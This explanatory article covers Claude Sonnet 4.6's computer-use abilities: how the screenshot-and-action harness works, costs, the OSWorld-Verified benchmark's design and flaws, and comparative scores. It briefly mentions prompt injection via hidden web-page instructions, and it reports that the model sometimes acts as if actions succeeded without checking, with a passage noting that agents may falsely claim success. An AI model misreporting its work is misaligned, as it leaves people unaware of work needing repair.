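# Claude Sonnet 4.6: computer-use abilities and benchmark results

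## What is computer use, and what did Claude Sonnet 4.6 bring to it?

Computer use is an AI model's ability to operate ordinary software as a person does, by looking at images of the screen and clicking, scrolling and typing. The American AI company Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February 2026 and advertised computer use as one of its improvements. The model scored 72.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a standard test of this skill. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that early users were seeing human-level ability at tasks such as filling out multi-step web forms, but acknowledged that the model "still lags behind the most skilled humans". The company has since released two newer Sonnet models.

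### The loop of screenshots and actions

A language model takes in text and images and puts out text. It can't operate a mouse or keyboard directly, so a separate program, called the harness, connects it to the computer. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model along with the user's request. The model returns an action in a fixed format, such as clicking at a certain point, typing some text or scrolling down three notches. The harness carries out the action, takes a new screenshot and sends that back. Each round of this loop is called a step. The loop ends when the model replies with text and no further action, or when the harness reaches a limit set by the developer. A model working in a loop like this is called an agent.

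Suppose a user wants an invoice marked as paid in an old accounting program, on a display of 2,560 by 1,440 pixels. The harness halves the screenshot's width and height, to 1,280 by 720, before sending it to the model. In the smaller image, the "Paid" checkbox is 412 pixels from the left edge and 305 from the top, so the model returns a left click at (412, 305). The harness doubles those coordinates to match the real display and clicks at (824, 610). The next screenshot shows a tick in the box, and the model returns a click on the "Save" button. A third screenshot shows a confirmation message, and the model tells the user the job is done.

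If the harness skipped the doubling, the click would land too far up and to the left. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the current documentation for developers, lists unscaled coordinates as the likely cause when clicks are consistently off in one direction. Some failures that look like the model misreading the screen are therefore bugs in the harness.

Clicking a checkbox is harder for the model than it looks, because the model has to find the box in a screenshot and work out its coordinates. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, a research post on the first version, describes the model counting pixels to work out how far to move the cursor. The researchers found that training it to count accurately was critical. They also compared its view of the screen to a flipbook, because it sees a series of screenshots rather than video. It therefore misses any notification that appears and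 disappears between two screenshots.

Screenshots also cost money. Anthropic charges by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long, and counts a screenshot as roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens. In the simplest loop, the harness resends every earlier screenshot with each call, so a fifty-step task sends the model 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 screenshots. Even at 1,000 tokens each, that is about 1.3 million tokens, or nearly $4 at Sonnet 4.6's input price of $3 per million. Developers reduce the cost by dropping old screenshots and by caching, which stores the repeated part of the conversation so that reading it again costs a tenth as much.

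### Why go through the screen at all

A developer would normally choose an API or code tools over computer use when they are available. Many programs have an API, an interface through which one program calls another directly. A booking system with an API accepts a name and a date as structured data and returns a confirmation or an error. The model doesn't have to interpret an image or click the right button, and a redesign of the window doesn't affect the process. A model that can run commands can rename five hundred files with one line, while the same job might take hundreds of clicks in the graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus that a person sees.

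But much software offers no such route. Anthropic said at the launch that almost every organisation has specialised systems and tools that predate modern interfaces. Automating them used to require a custom connector for each one. A model that can work the GUI needs no connector, because the GUI is already there for human staff.

Computer use is still slow, though. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* (a product announcement from August 2026) includes a testimonial from a customer whose agents work inside healthcare and insurance systems that have no API. An update to the tool cut the customer's longest claims workflow from 32 minutes to 13. Anthropic chose the testimonial, so the improvement may not be typical, but the original time gives an idea of the pace. Anthropic steers developers towards jobs where speed isn't critical, such as background research and software testing.

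Every web page has a DOM, a structured text description of its headings, fields and buttons. A harness can give the model the DOM along with the screenshot, so the model can select "the field labelled Postcode" instead of a point on the screen. Anthropic added a browser tool of this kind in August 2026 and described it as more reliable than screenshots alone.

In practice, developers combine these routes. For example, the sample request in Anthropic's documentation gives the model a command line and a text editor along with the screen. A result on a "computer" task can therefore depend both on which tools the harness supplied and on how well the model uses a mouse.

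### From the 2024 beta to the current tool

Anthropic first offered computer use on 22 October 2024, as a public beta with an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) described the feature as "still experimental—at times cumbersome and error-prone". The model had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming, and the company encouraged developers to begin with low-risk tasks. On the original OSWorld test, the model scored 14.9% using only screenshots, compared with 7.8% for the next-best system. It scored 22.0% when allowed more steps.

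The research post reports that while Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations, the model accidentally stopped a long screen recording, and all the footage was lost. In another session it broke off from a coding task and started looking through photographs of Yellowstone National Park. The researchers were optimistic because they had trained the model on only a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, and it generalised to other software faster than they expected. They argued that the model could now work with the tools people already use, whereas developers had previously built special tools to fit the model.

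Since that first day, Anthropic has supplied only the model and left the computer to the developer. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) summed this up in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* as "You provide the computer". OpenAI's Code Interpreter, by contrast, ran on machines that OpenAI hosted.

Anthropic gives the developer a defined set of actions that the model can request. The current version has 17, including taking a screenshot, clicking in several ways, dragging, scrolling, typing, pressing key combinations, waiting for a program to load, and zooming in on a region to read small print. The developer writes the code that performs each action. Anthropic publishes a working example that runs a small Linux desktop, with Firefox and LibreOffice, inside a container (a sealed-off environment on the host machine).

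The isolation matters because a web page can contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the model, an attack known as prompt injection, and because the model also makes mistakes when no one is attacking it. Anthropic warns that it may invent coordinates, struggle with dropdown menus and scrollbars, or need several attempts at a complex spreadsheet operation. It also "sometimes acts as if its actions succeeded" without checking, so Anthropic suggests instructing it to take a screenshot after every step and judge whether the step worked. For tasks that need perfect precision or involve sensitive information, Anthropic tells developers to keep a person in charge.

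Sonnet 4.6 uses the November 2025 version of the computer-use tool, which is still in beta, and cannot use the newest version. In the November version, the model sends one action per call, and zooming is off unless the developer turns it on. In the newest version, a model can send several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot, and the harness runs them in order and stops at the first failure.

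### The February 2026 release

Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model from November 2025, already used that older tool version, so the gain with Sonnet 4.6 was in how well a mid-priced model chose its actions, not in the mechanism. Anthropic sells its models in tiers, with Haiku the small and cheap one, Sonnet in the middle and Opus above it. In its launch post, Anthropic presented Sonnet 4.6 as doing work that had previously required an Opus model. It cost the same as the previous model, Sonnet 4.5, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

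Sonnet 4.6 also became the default model on Anthropic's Free and Pro plans, in both the claude.ai chatbot and Claude Cowork, an app for delegating office work. This did not give every user an agent that could control their desktop. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, paying subscribers already had a beta extension that let Claude act inside the Chrome browser. Control of the whole desktop became available on the Pro and Max plans only on 23 March 2026, as a research preview.

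Two settings, thinking and effort, affect how the model performs. Thinking is text in which the model reasons before it answers or acts. Sonnet 4.6 launched with "extended thinking", which allows longer reasoning, and "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides when a task needs more of it. Developers set the effort level to control how much work the model does. More effort generally uses more tokens and costs more. A test score applies to the settings used in that test, so a customer running the model on cheaper settings may get different results.

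Newer Sonnet models soon superseded Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 at a lower price on 30 June 2026 and made it the default on the Free and Pro plans. Anthropic's cost and performance curves put Sonnet 5 strictly ahead of Sonnet 4.6 on OSWorld-Verified. Sonnet 5.5 followed on 28 September. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), it costs the same as Sonnet 5 and is more than 30% faster. Simon Willison noted in *Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) that it had become the model on the free tier.

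| Model | Released | Input / output price per million tokens | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | $3 / $15 | Retired 30 November 2026 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | $3 / $15 | Active (legacy) |
| Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | $2 / $10 | Active |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 28 September 2026 | $2 / $10 | Active, current Sonnet |

Developers can still buy access to Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic and through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds, though it now costs 50% more than its better successors. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.6*, the model's reference page, lists it as "Active (legacy)", with extended thinking deprecated and effort set to high by default. "Legacy" means that the model will get no more updates and may be withdrawn later. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives 17 February 2027 as the earliest possible retirement date, and the company promises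 at least 60 days' notice. GitHub (2026) announced in July that it would drop the model from its Copilot coding assistant on 1 September, except for individual subscribers on annual plans.

Much of what Anthropic wrote about Sonnet 4.6 compared it with its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5. Now that Sonnet 4.5 has been retired, outsiders can no longer rerun the comparison on Anthropic's own service. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of access among the downsides of retiring models.

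### Benchmarks and the system card

Most of the evidence about Sonnet 4.6 comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so people can use it to compare models. The tasks may not resemble real work, and the scoring may be faulty. The model may also have learned the tasks or their answers in training because they were online, a problem AI developers call contamination.

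Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives May 2025 as the end of the public web data, but the company's current reference page gives January 2026 as the training cutoff. OSWorld-Verified came out between those dates, in July 2025. Its predecessor, OSWorld, was in use by October 2024, so the training data could include some benchmark material under either date.

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model's safety and abilities before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 4.6 runs to more than 130 pages. Besides ability tests, it covers how the model handled harmful requests, whether it took unapproved actions while using a GUI, and how often hidden instructions hijacked it. Anthropic ran the tests in-house except where it names an outside group, and it ran most of them on the version that customers received. The card is somewhat less detailed than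 the one for the larger Opus 4.6 because, according to Anthropic, Sonnet 4.6 did not advance the frontier. Anthropic (2026) also publishes short summaries of its cards on its Transparency Hub website, but the full card describes the methods.

Anthropic published the card with the model and revised it on 6 March 2026, after an improved check for cheating detected more cases on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate facts on the web. The model's best score working alone fell from 74.72% to 74.01%, and its score as a team of agents fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. The only other change moved a misplaced heading, so the computer-use figures are the same in both editions, but the March edition is the one to cite.

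## How does OSWorld-Verified test computer use, and how sound is it?

OSWorld-Verified tests whether an agent can finish short, everyday tasks on a simulated Linux computer. A script checks only the state of the computer at the end, not the steps the agent took. The tasks resemble things people do, but about a tenth have serious errors. An agent that writes code also needs little or no clicking for nearly half of all the tasks.

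### How a task works

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the original benchmark, *OSWorld*, which has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. They found tasks in forums, tutorials and how-to videos, and took 84 from older benchmarks. They found few examples online of tasks that combine several applications, so they invented many of these themselves. Nine of the authors, all computer science students, spent about 1,800 hours on the work. For each task, two authors who hadn't written it tried to complete it, and the team then revised unclear instructions and faulty checks.

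Thirty of the tasks are impossible, usually because they ask for a feature that the software no longer has or never had. The agent passes these by declaring that the task can't be done.

| Software | Tasks | Impossible tasks | What the grading script usually examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice (spreadsheets, documents, slides) | 117 | 2 | The saved file |
| Several applications together | 101 | 1 | Depends on the task |
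| Chrome (web browser) | 46 | 3 | The open page, its source code or the browser's data |
| GIMP (image editor) | 26 | 10 | The finished image or GIMP's settings |
| Ubuntu itself | 24 | 5 | Depends on the task |
| VS Code (code editor) | 23 | 5 | The edited files or the editor's settings |
| VLC (media player) | 17 | 3 | The player's status, its settings or an output file |
| Thunderbird (email) | 15 | 1 | The account's files or the message window |

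Before each task, the harness boots a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software, and restores it to a saved snapshot. It then downloads any files the task needs and opens the right programs. The benchmark has 302 starting states, many of them partway through a job, because people often want help at that point.

An agent's success on a task can depend on how the screen is arranged at the start. Xie and colleagues took 28 tasks on which an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4V did fairly well, then moved the windows, shrank them or cluttered the screen with other programs. The agent's success rate fell by roughly 60% to 80%. GPT-4V was a weak agent by today's standards, but a normal OSWorld run still uses only one starting arrangement per task.

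In the conference version of the paper, Xie and colleagues printed the configuration of one task, in which a user wants recent spending added to a bookkeeping spreadsheet. It runs like this:

1. The harness downloads a file called my_bookkeeping.xlsx and several images of receipts, and opens the spreadsheet in LibreOffice Calc.
2. The agent receives the user's request and a view of the screen. It has to read the receipts, work out which figures belong in the sheet and enter them. It acts by writing short lines of Python code that move the mouse or press keys, such as click(300, 540).
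3. The agent stops by issuing the command DONE, or FAIL if it thinks the task is impossible. If it does neither, the harness stops it at a step limit, which was 15 in the original experiments.
4. The harness brings the spreadsheet window to the front and copies the finished file out of the virtual machine.
5. The harness fetches a reference spreadsheet with the correct entries and runs a function called compare_table, which compares specified ranges of cells in the two files.

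The function returns a mark between 0 and 1. Most marks are 0 or 1, though some graders give partial credit. The benchmark score is the average over all tasks. An agent that answered FAIL to everything would score 30 out of 369, or about 8%. The best agent in the 2024 study scored 12.24%, so correct refusals could make up a noticeable part of a low score, but they matter much less now that agents score far higher.

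The benchmark has 134 evaluation functions. For a request to delete Amazon's cookies, the evaluation script checks Chrome's cookie data for any from amazon.com. For a request to add recipients to a draft email, it reads the "To" field through the accessibility tree, a text description, also used by screen readers, of the windows and controls on the screen.

These checks are objective but narrow. Judging by the simplified cookie script in the paper, an agent that deleted every cookie in the browser would pass, even though doing so would log the user out of every other site. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that their functions "pay little attention to potential unnecessary damaging actions", and said they had found no efficient way to detect side effects.

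### What the July 2025 repair changed

OSWorld's developers spent 400 hours on checks before release, but writing accurate graders took more work than they had expected. XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group that maintains the benchmark, described about 300 user-reported problems in *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025). A team of around ten people spent two months checking and fixing them. Some of the reports came from Anthropic, OpenAI and ByteDance, so companies whose models compete on the benchmark had some influence on the fixes.

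Many of the faults came from the live web. Some sites had begun to block agents as bots, speedtest.net had removed an export button that a task needed, and booking tasks had gone out of date. The team replaced some sites with similar ones and extended the booking period from four months to more than eight.

In other cases, the grader marked an agent wrong when it had done the task correctly. One task asks for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, but it is unclear whether the blank line between them should change too. The team decided that either answer should pass. The team had also labelled changing the VS Code background as impossible, though an agent could do it by installing an extension. Other graders had rejected spreadsheets over formatting differences, such as a missing dollar sign. The repaired document grader now gives partial marks instead of only a pass or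 fail.

The setup could also fail before the agent acted. One task asks the agent to paste a screenshot "where my cursor is located", and the harness positions the cursor by pressing the down arrow eight times. If LibreOffice Writer was still loading, the key presses came too early. The repaired harness waits for a file to open before continuing.

XLANG Lab also added support for running the tests on Amazon's cloud, with up to 50 virtual machines at once, which cut a full run from more than ten hours to under one. Testers had previously used their own hardware, and the lab found that a faster machine could produce a better score. The lab now offers to run agents itself and lists those results separately from the ones developers report.

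An agent that behaved the same way before and after the repair could therefore get two different scores. It might gain marks from a fairer grader, or lose a mark for declaring a task impossible after the team had found a way to do it. XLANG Lab called the repair an "in-place upgrade" and mostly changed graders instead of tasks, to keep new scores as consistent as possible with old ones. It still asks people to compare results from the new version only with each other.

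Two scores from after the repair can also be based on different tasks or step limits. On XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* website, the benchmark's maintainers allow testers to leave out eight tasks that use Google Drive, because network problems often break their setup. That leaves 361 tasks. An agent that scored 72.5% on those would score between 70.9% and 73.1% on the full set, depending on how it did on the other eight. The step limit can matter far more. In XLANG Lab's own reruns, OpenAI's o3 scored between 9.1% and 23.0%, depending on how many steps it was allowed.

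### Epoch AI's audit

The most detailed outside check of the benchmark is by Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, which examined the repaired edition without the eight Google Drive tasks. One of the audit's two authors reviewed all 361 tasks and judged whether each had serious errors, whether an agent could do it entirely from a terminal (a window for typing commands), and whether code could replace much of the clicking. The other author gave a second opinion on a random sample. The published percentages reflect how often the two agreed, so they are estimates based on two people's judgment.

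Epoch AI thought most of the tasks were realistic but simple, typically one part of a larger job. Its figures for task length come from *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025), which gives the fewest clicks, text entries and key presses that each task needs. Most tasks need fewer than ten of these actions. The median is six, which is enough to fill the background layer of an image with green. About 12% of tasks need more than 20 actions and 5% need more than 50. The longest example in the audit, marking a set of multiple-choice exam papers and entering the results in a spreadsheet, needs 104. These counts date from June 2025, just before the repair, which is unlikely to have changed them much.

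About 15% of the tasks need only the terminal. For instance, an agent can install a VS Code extension with a single command. For another 30%, the obvious method is the graphical interface, but an agent can do much of the work with code. In one task, the agent must fill every blank cell in a range with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can find out which file is open and edit it with a few lines of Python. The grader accepts either method because it checks only the finished file.

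Epoch AI found that agents with tools for running code scored considerably higher than agents limited to the GUI. It also found that Claude Sonnet 4 downloaded software packages for editing spreadsheets, even though its harness gave it no tool for running code.

This makes it hard to read an OSWorld score as a measure of skill with a mouse. An agent that completed all of the 45% of tasks that can be done mostly or entirely with code, and half of the rest, would score 72.5%, the same as Sonnet 4.6. Nothing in the audit suggests that Sonnet 4.6's score breaks down this way, and the 30% still involve some use of the screen, but the overall score can't rule it out. Using code is often the better way to do a job, so these tasks belong in a broad test of computer use. But success on them is much weaker evidence that an agent could work an old accounting program with no file to edit and no command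 line.

The audit also found that working out what the user meant was often the hardest part of a task. One instruction asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on three slides to the right, centre and left. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides the box is part of a group. One auditor thought the task was hopelessly ambiguous, while the other guessed the intended answer. An assistant needs to make sensible guesses about vague requests, but this is a different skill from operating the software.

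Epoch AI found it difficult to estimate how many tasks are ambiguous, because the judgement is subjective. It suggested an upper limit of 28%, since people completed about 72% of tasks in the original study. I would not rely on that limit, because a person can guess right on an ambiguous task, and people also fail for other reasons.

About 10% of the tasks have serious errors, which Epoch AI says is not unusual for an AI benchmark. In one, the reference answer to a calculation is 24.93, while the auditors got 25.27. Another task is to find rental cars from the 10th to the 11th of the month, but the grader also requires pickup and return at noon, which isn't in the instruction. Some graders are too lenient. In one task, a user complains that a spreadsheet's cells are too big, and the agent passes if it zooms out at all, even to an unreadable 10%. These errors can raise or lower a score, so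 simply adding ten points would not correct for them.

Another 10% or so of the tasks depend on live websites. After the repair, the grader for a task about finding a cheap hotel still looked for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass. Epoch AI also found that XLANG Lab had edited about 10% of the task instructions since July 2025. It reported that the July repair had changed most of the instructions, which is hard to reconcile with XLANG Lab's statement that it did this only when absolutely necessary.

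The reference answers are public and the virtual machines are connected to the internet, so an agent could in principle download the correct file. Epoch AI knew of no case where this had happened.

XLANG Lab does not appear to have replied to the audit publicly. Its post about the repair had already described ambiguous instructions, overly strict graders and changing websites, so the two groups agree on the kinds of fault. The audit adds an estimate of how many faults remained after the repair. Epoch AI still concluded that much of the rise in scores since 2024 reflects real improvement in computer use.

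### Grading the steps as well as the result

The repair and the audit left in place the basic method of checking only the final state. In September 2026, a team at the chipmaker NVIDIA published *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that grades the work along the way. It divides 305 new tasks into 2,814 subgoals, each of which depends on the ones before it. Language models drafted the tasks and subgoals, and human annotators removed unclear tasks and corrected the subgoals. The annotators then labelled recorded attempts step by step, producing 67,264 labels in more than 5,000 hours of work.

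In one example from the annotation guidelines, the agent has four subgoals: open a presentation, add a slide at the end, title it "Closing remarks" and save the file under a new name. When the agent clicks the "New Slide" button, the annotator records which subgoal the agent is working on, whether that subgoal is possible, whether the click made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. If the agent then checks again that the slide is there, the annotator marks that step as no progress.

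People can't label every new agent's attempts at that cost, so Wang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge. It matched the human labels on whether an agent had completed a subgoal 94.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for a second person. It was much worse at judging whether a single step had made progress, scoring 74.7 on an agreement scale that runs to 100, compared with 94.1 for people. The figures for completed tasks are therefore more trustworthy than those for individual clicks and keystrokes. The judge also gets only screenshots, actions and the agent's written reasoning, while OSWorld's scripts open the finished file and can catch a mistake that never appeared on the screen.

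Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 completed every feasible subgoal in 75.7% of the tasks, compared with a score of 83.4% on OSWorld. The gap is partly due to stricter grading, but the tasks are also harder. They use an average of 3.45 applications each, against 1.34 in OSWorld, and some run on unfamiliar versions of Linux. The older Opus 4.8 scored higher than Opus 5, at 77.7%, but with one run per model, that lead of about six tasks could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues did not test Sonnet 4.6, but its successor, Sonnet 5, scored 76.4%.

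Some models that had looked similar scored far apart on the new tasks. MiniMax M3, a model with downloadable weights, scored 75.2% on OSWorld, about 8 points behind Opus 5. On OSWorld-Pro it scored 28.9%, nearly 47 points behind. The researchers found that its clicks often missed the intended button, which rarely happened with the leading models.

Step-by-step grading also shows how far an agent got before it failed. If a task has ten subgoals and the last one creates the finished file, OSWorld gives zero both to an agent that fails at the first subgoal and to one that fails at the ninth. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol finished almost the same share of whole tasks (75.7% and 74.8%), but GPT-5.6 Sol completed 93.1% of the feasible subgoals and Opus 5 completed 85.6%. This suggests that Opus 5 left more of the job undone when it failed.

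A successful result can also hide wasted effort. In one attempt, Opus 5 spent 59 consecutive steps on actions unrelated to the goal. Sonnet 5 took an average of 9.9 steps for each subgoal it completed, about twice as many as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also spent an average of 39.8 steps on subgoals that turned out to be impossible, compared with 9.5 for Opus 5. A user waiting for an agent to give up would notice that difference, but a script that checked only the end state would give both agents the same score.

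XLANG Lab has also moved towards more detailed grading with its separate OSWorld 2.0, which scores many weighted checkpoints within each task, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*.

### What a score supports

A high score on OSWorld-Verified is good evidence that an agent can finish short tasks in common free software on Ubuntu, within the test's harness and step limit. A gap of two or three points is much weaker evidence that one agent is better than another, especially if the developers tested them at different times or with different setups.

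The score doesn't measure speed, because the harness limits the number of steps and not the time. Abhyankar and colleagues found that the leading agents of mid-2025 could take tens of minutes on tasks that people finish in a few minutes. Most of the delay came from calls to large models to plan and to review the agent's actions.

The OSWorld-Verified score also doesn't include cost. On OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol completed nearly the same share of tasks, but Luna cost $0.51 per task and Sol $9.56. Sonnet 5 cost $2.47 per task.

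An OSWorld-Verified score also doesn't show how closely an employer would need to supervise the agent. The agent can't ask the user questions during a task, so it has to guess when an instruction is unclear. If it fails a task that was possible, it gets zero whether it reports the failure or wrongly claims success. In an office, the false claim would be much worse, because nobody would know to fix the work.

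OSWorld-Verified also has a gap in its coverage of unusual software. Sonnet 5 completed about 82% of the OSWorld-Pro tasks that tested less common applications, but only 60.8% of those that tested different versions of Linux and different desktop layouts. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the unfamiliar systems than on the rest, so this weakness varies by model. There is little evidence on whether results carry over to Windows. Xie and colleagues adapted 43 tasks to Windows and found a correlation of 0.7 between GPT-4V's results on the original and adapted versions, but the model completed fewer than 5% of the tasks in either version. XLANG Lab also said it had avoided tasks that take a long time, require deep professional expertise, involve understanding video or depend on reacting in real time.

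## What did Sonnet 4.6 score, and how do other models compare?

Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Sonnet 4.6 completed 72.5% of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, level with the company's larger Opus 4.6 and 11 points above Sonnet 4.5. In June, Anthropic changed its test set-up, retested the model and got 78.5%. The benchmark's official leaderboard lists it at 72.1%. Other models have since scored higher. By August 2026, the best single model on the leaderboard had scored 86.0%, and the best agent system, which wraps extra software around one or more models, had scored 90.2%.

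### The February result

For the February test, Anthropic used a 1,920-by-1,080-pixel screen and allowed at most 100 steps per task. The 72.5% success rate is the average of five runs of the whole benchmark, with one attempt at each task per run.

Sonnet 4.6 used adaptive thinking and "max" effort instead of the default, "high". Customers who keep the default may not get much worse results, since Sonnet 4.6 did slightly better at high effort than at max on two other tests in the system card, one of visual puzzles and one of diagnosing software failures.

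Among Anthropic's other models, Opus 4.6 scored 72.7% on OSWorld-Verified, Opus 4.5 scored 66.3% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.4%. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 practically tied, since the 0.2-point gap between them is less than one task in a set of about 360.

The improvement over Sonnet 4.5 looks larger when measured by failures. The failure rate fell from 38.6% to 27.5%. On the 361-task version of the benchmark, that is a drop from about 139 failed tasks to 99, or about 29% fewer.

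### The margin of error

If the benchmark had 369 different tasks of the same kind, Sonnet 4.6's score would change somewhat, because the new tasks would happen to be a little easier or harder. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks completed and n is the number of tasks. For Sonnet 4.6 it is √(0.725 × 0.275 / 369), or about 2.3 points. Two standard errors on either side give a range of roughly 68% to 77% for its success rate on tasks like these.

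Running the benchmark five times doesn't remove this uncertainty, because every run uses the same tasks. The formula slightly overstates the uncertainty if the model passes some tasks on one run and fails them on another.

The 11.1-point gain over Sonnet 4.5 is too large to be luck. It is more than three times the standard error of the difference, which would be about 3.4 points if the two scores had independent errors. The 6.2-point lead over Opus 4.5 is a little under two standard errors, so it is probably real but less certain. Both calculations probably overstate the error, because the models were tested on the same tasks and an unusually easy set would have raised both scores. Calculating the exact error would require each model's results on each task.

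Scores also vary between runs on the same tasks. In Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official leaderboard, one agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a standard deviation of 1.5 points over ten runs. With that much variation, a single run could easily score a point or two above or below the average, while an average of five runs would typically be within about 0.7 points of it.

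### Later measurements of the same model

At least three later tests used Sonnet 4.6, and two of them gave much higher scores.

| Test of Sonnet 4.6 | Score | Runs | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 72.5% | 5 | Up to 16,000 tokens per turn |
| Official leaderboard, March 2026 | 72.1% | 1 | Model alone, without a separate tool for running code |
| Official leaderboard, May 2026 | 81.5% | 1 | Inside the Pointer agent system, which can run code |
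| Anthropic, June 2026 | 78.5% | 5 | Repaired zoom tool, up to 128,000 tokens per turn |

The March result is the best outside check on Anthropic's original number, and the two agree to within half a point. But the benchmark's maintainers don't always run the agent themselves. According to Xie and colleagues, a trusted institution can instead send the maintainers its monitoring data and a record of what the agent did. Some "verified" results may therefore rest on a review of the developer's own run.

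Anthropic published the 78.5% score in the system card for Sonnet 5, where it acknowledged that it had been "underreporting" Sonnet 4.6's performance. It had made two changes that together raised the score by 6 points, or about 22 tasks, without changing the model. It fixed a bug that occurred in the tool for zooming in on part of the screen when the model sent several actions together, and it raised the limit on the model's output per turn, including thinking, from 16,000 tokens to 128,000. Anthropic did not report how much each change contributed.

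The zoom bug also suggests that Anthropic's test harness let Sonnet 4.6 send actions in batches. The public computer-use tool for that model takes one action per call, so a developer using it might not reproduce either of Anthropic's scores exactly.

Sonnet 5 scored 81.2% under the revised set-up, 2.7 points (about ten tasks) higher than Sonnet 4.6's 78.5% under the same set-up. Comparing it with Sonnet 4.6's better-known 72.5%, which came from the old set-up, would overstate the gain as 8.7 points. Sonnet 4.6's 78.5% also doesn't show that it is better than the larger Opus 4.6, whose 72.7% came from the old set-up.

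### The Sonnet series since 2024

Anthropic's published scores start at 14.9%, for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The technology site GReverse gives 28.0% for Sonnet 3.7, which came out four months later, and Sonnet 4.6 reached 72.5% a year after that. GReverse describes the overall rise as a five-fold increase in sixteen months.

That comparison mixes two tests. Anthropic noted under the chart in its launch post that scores before Sonnet 4.5 come from the original OSWorld, and those from Sonnet 4.5 onwards from OSWorld-Verified. The five-fold figure also starts from the lower of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two results. From the higher one, 22.0%, the increase is a little over three-fold.

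The official leaderboard has a more consistent series, because its maintainers ran some older models on the repaired benchmark.

| Model | Released | Published score | Test behind the published score | Official OSWorld-Verified score, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 2024 | 14.9% | Original OSWorld | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 28.0% | Original OSWorld | 35.6% |
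| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | – | – | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 61.4% | OSWorld-Verified | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | February 2026 | 72.5% | OSWorld-Verified | 72.1% |

Sonnet 3.7 scored 7.6 points higher on the repaired test than it did at launch. Fairer grading may explain part of the difference, and different settings the rest. Either way, some of the rise in published scores from 28.0% to 61.4% did not come from better models.

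On the official series, the score doubled in the year between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.6. The largest jump was 21.5 points, from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, in about four months. Sonnet 4.6 added 9.2 points, slightly less than the 11.1 it gained in Anthropic's own tests.

The leaderboard also has results for the earlier models at lower step limits. Raising the limit from 15 steps to 100 added 8.5 points for Sonnet 3.7, 10.2 for Sonnet 4 and 20.0 for Sonnet 4.5. The two older models gained nothing beyond 50 steps, while Sonnet 4.5 gained almost 5 more points. Sonnet 4.5 apparently made better use of the extra steps, perhaps because it could recover from a mistake instead of repeating it. Yutori lists no results for Sonnet 4.6 at the lower limits, so it is unclear whether the trend continued.

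### Other developers' models in early 2026

Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.6 compares it with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on many tests, but the OSWorld-Verified row is blank for both. Some blog posts give GPT-5.2 a score of 38.2%, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* (2026) lists that score for GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of the model for programming. GPT-5.2 itself scored 37.9%.

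In March 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* raised GPT-5.2's score to 47.3% without explaining the increase. The new score cuts Sonnet 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2 from about 35 points to 25. The announcement also confirms the 75.0% often reported for GPT-5.4.

| Model | Developer | Score | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 75.0% | Developer |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 74.0% (first published as 64.7%) | Developer |
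| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 72.7% | Developer |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 72.5% (78.5% in the June retest) | Developer |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 66.3% | Developer |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 63.3% | Official leaderboard |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 61.4% | Developer |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 47.3% (first published as 37.9%) | Developer |

GPT-5.3-Codex gained 9.3 points when OpenAI added an option to send the model screenshots at their original resolution. OpenAI also wrote that early API users saw strong gains in click accuracy with more detailed images. This makes sense because a small button is harder to find in a shrunken screenshot.

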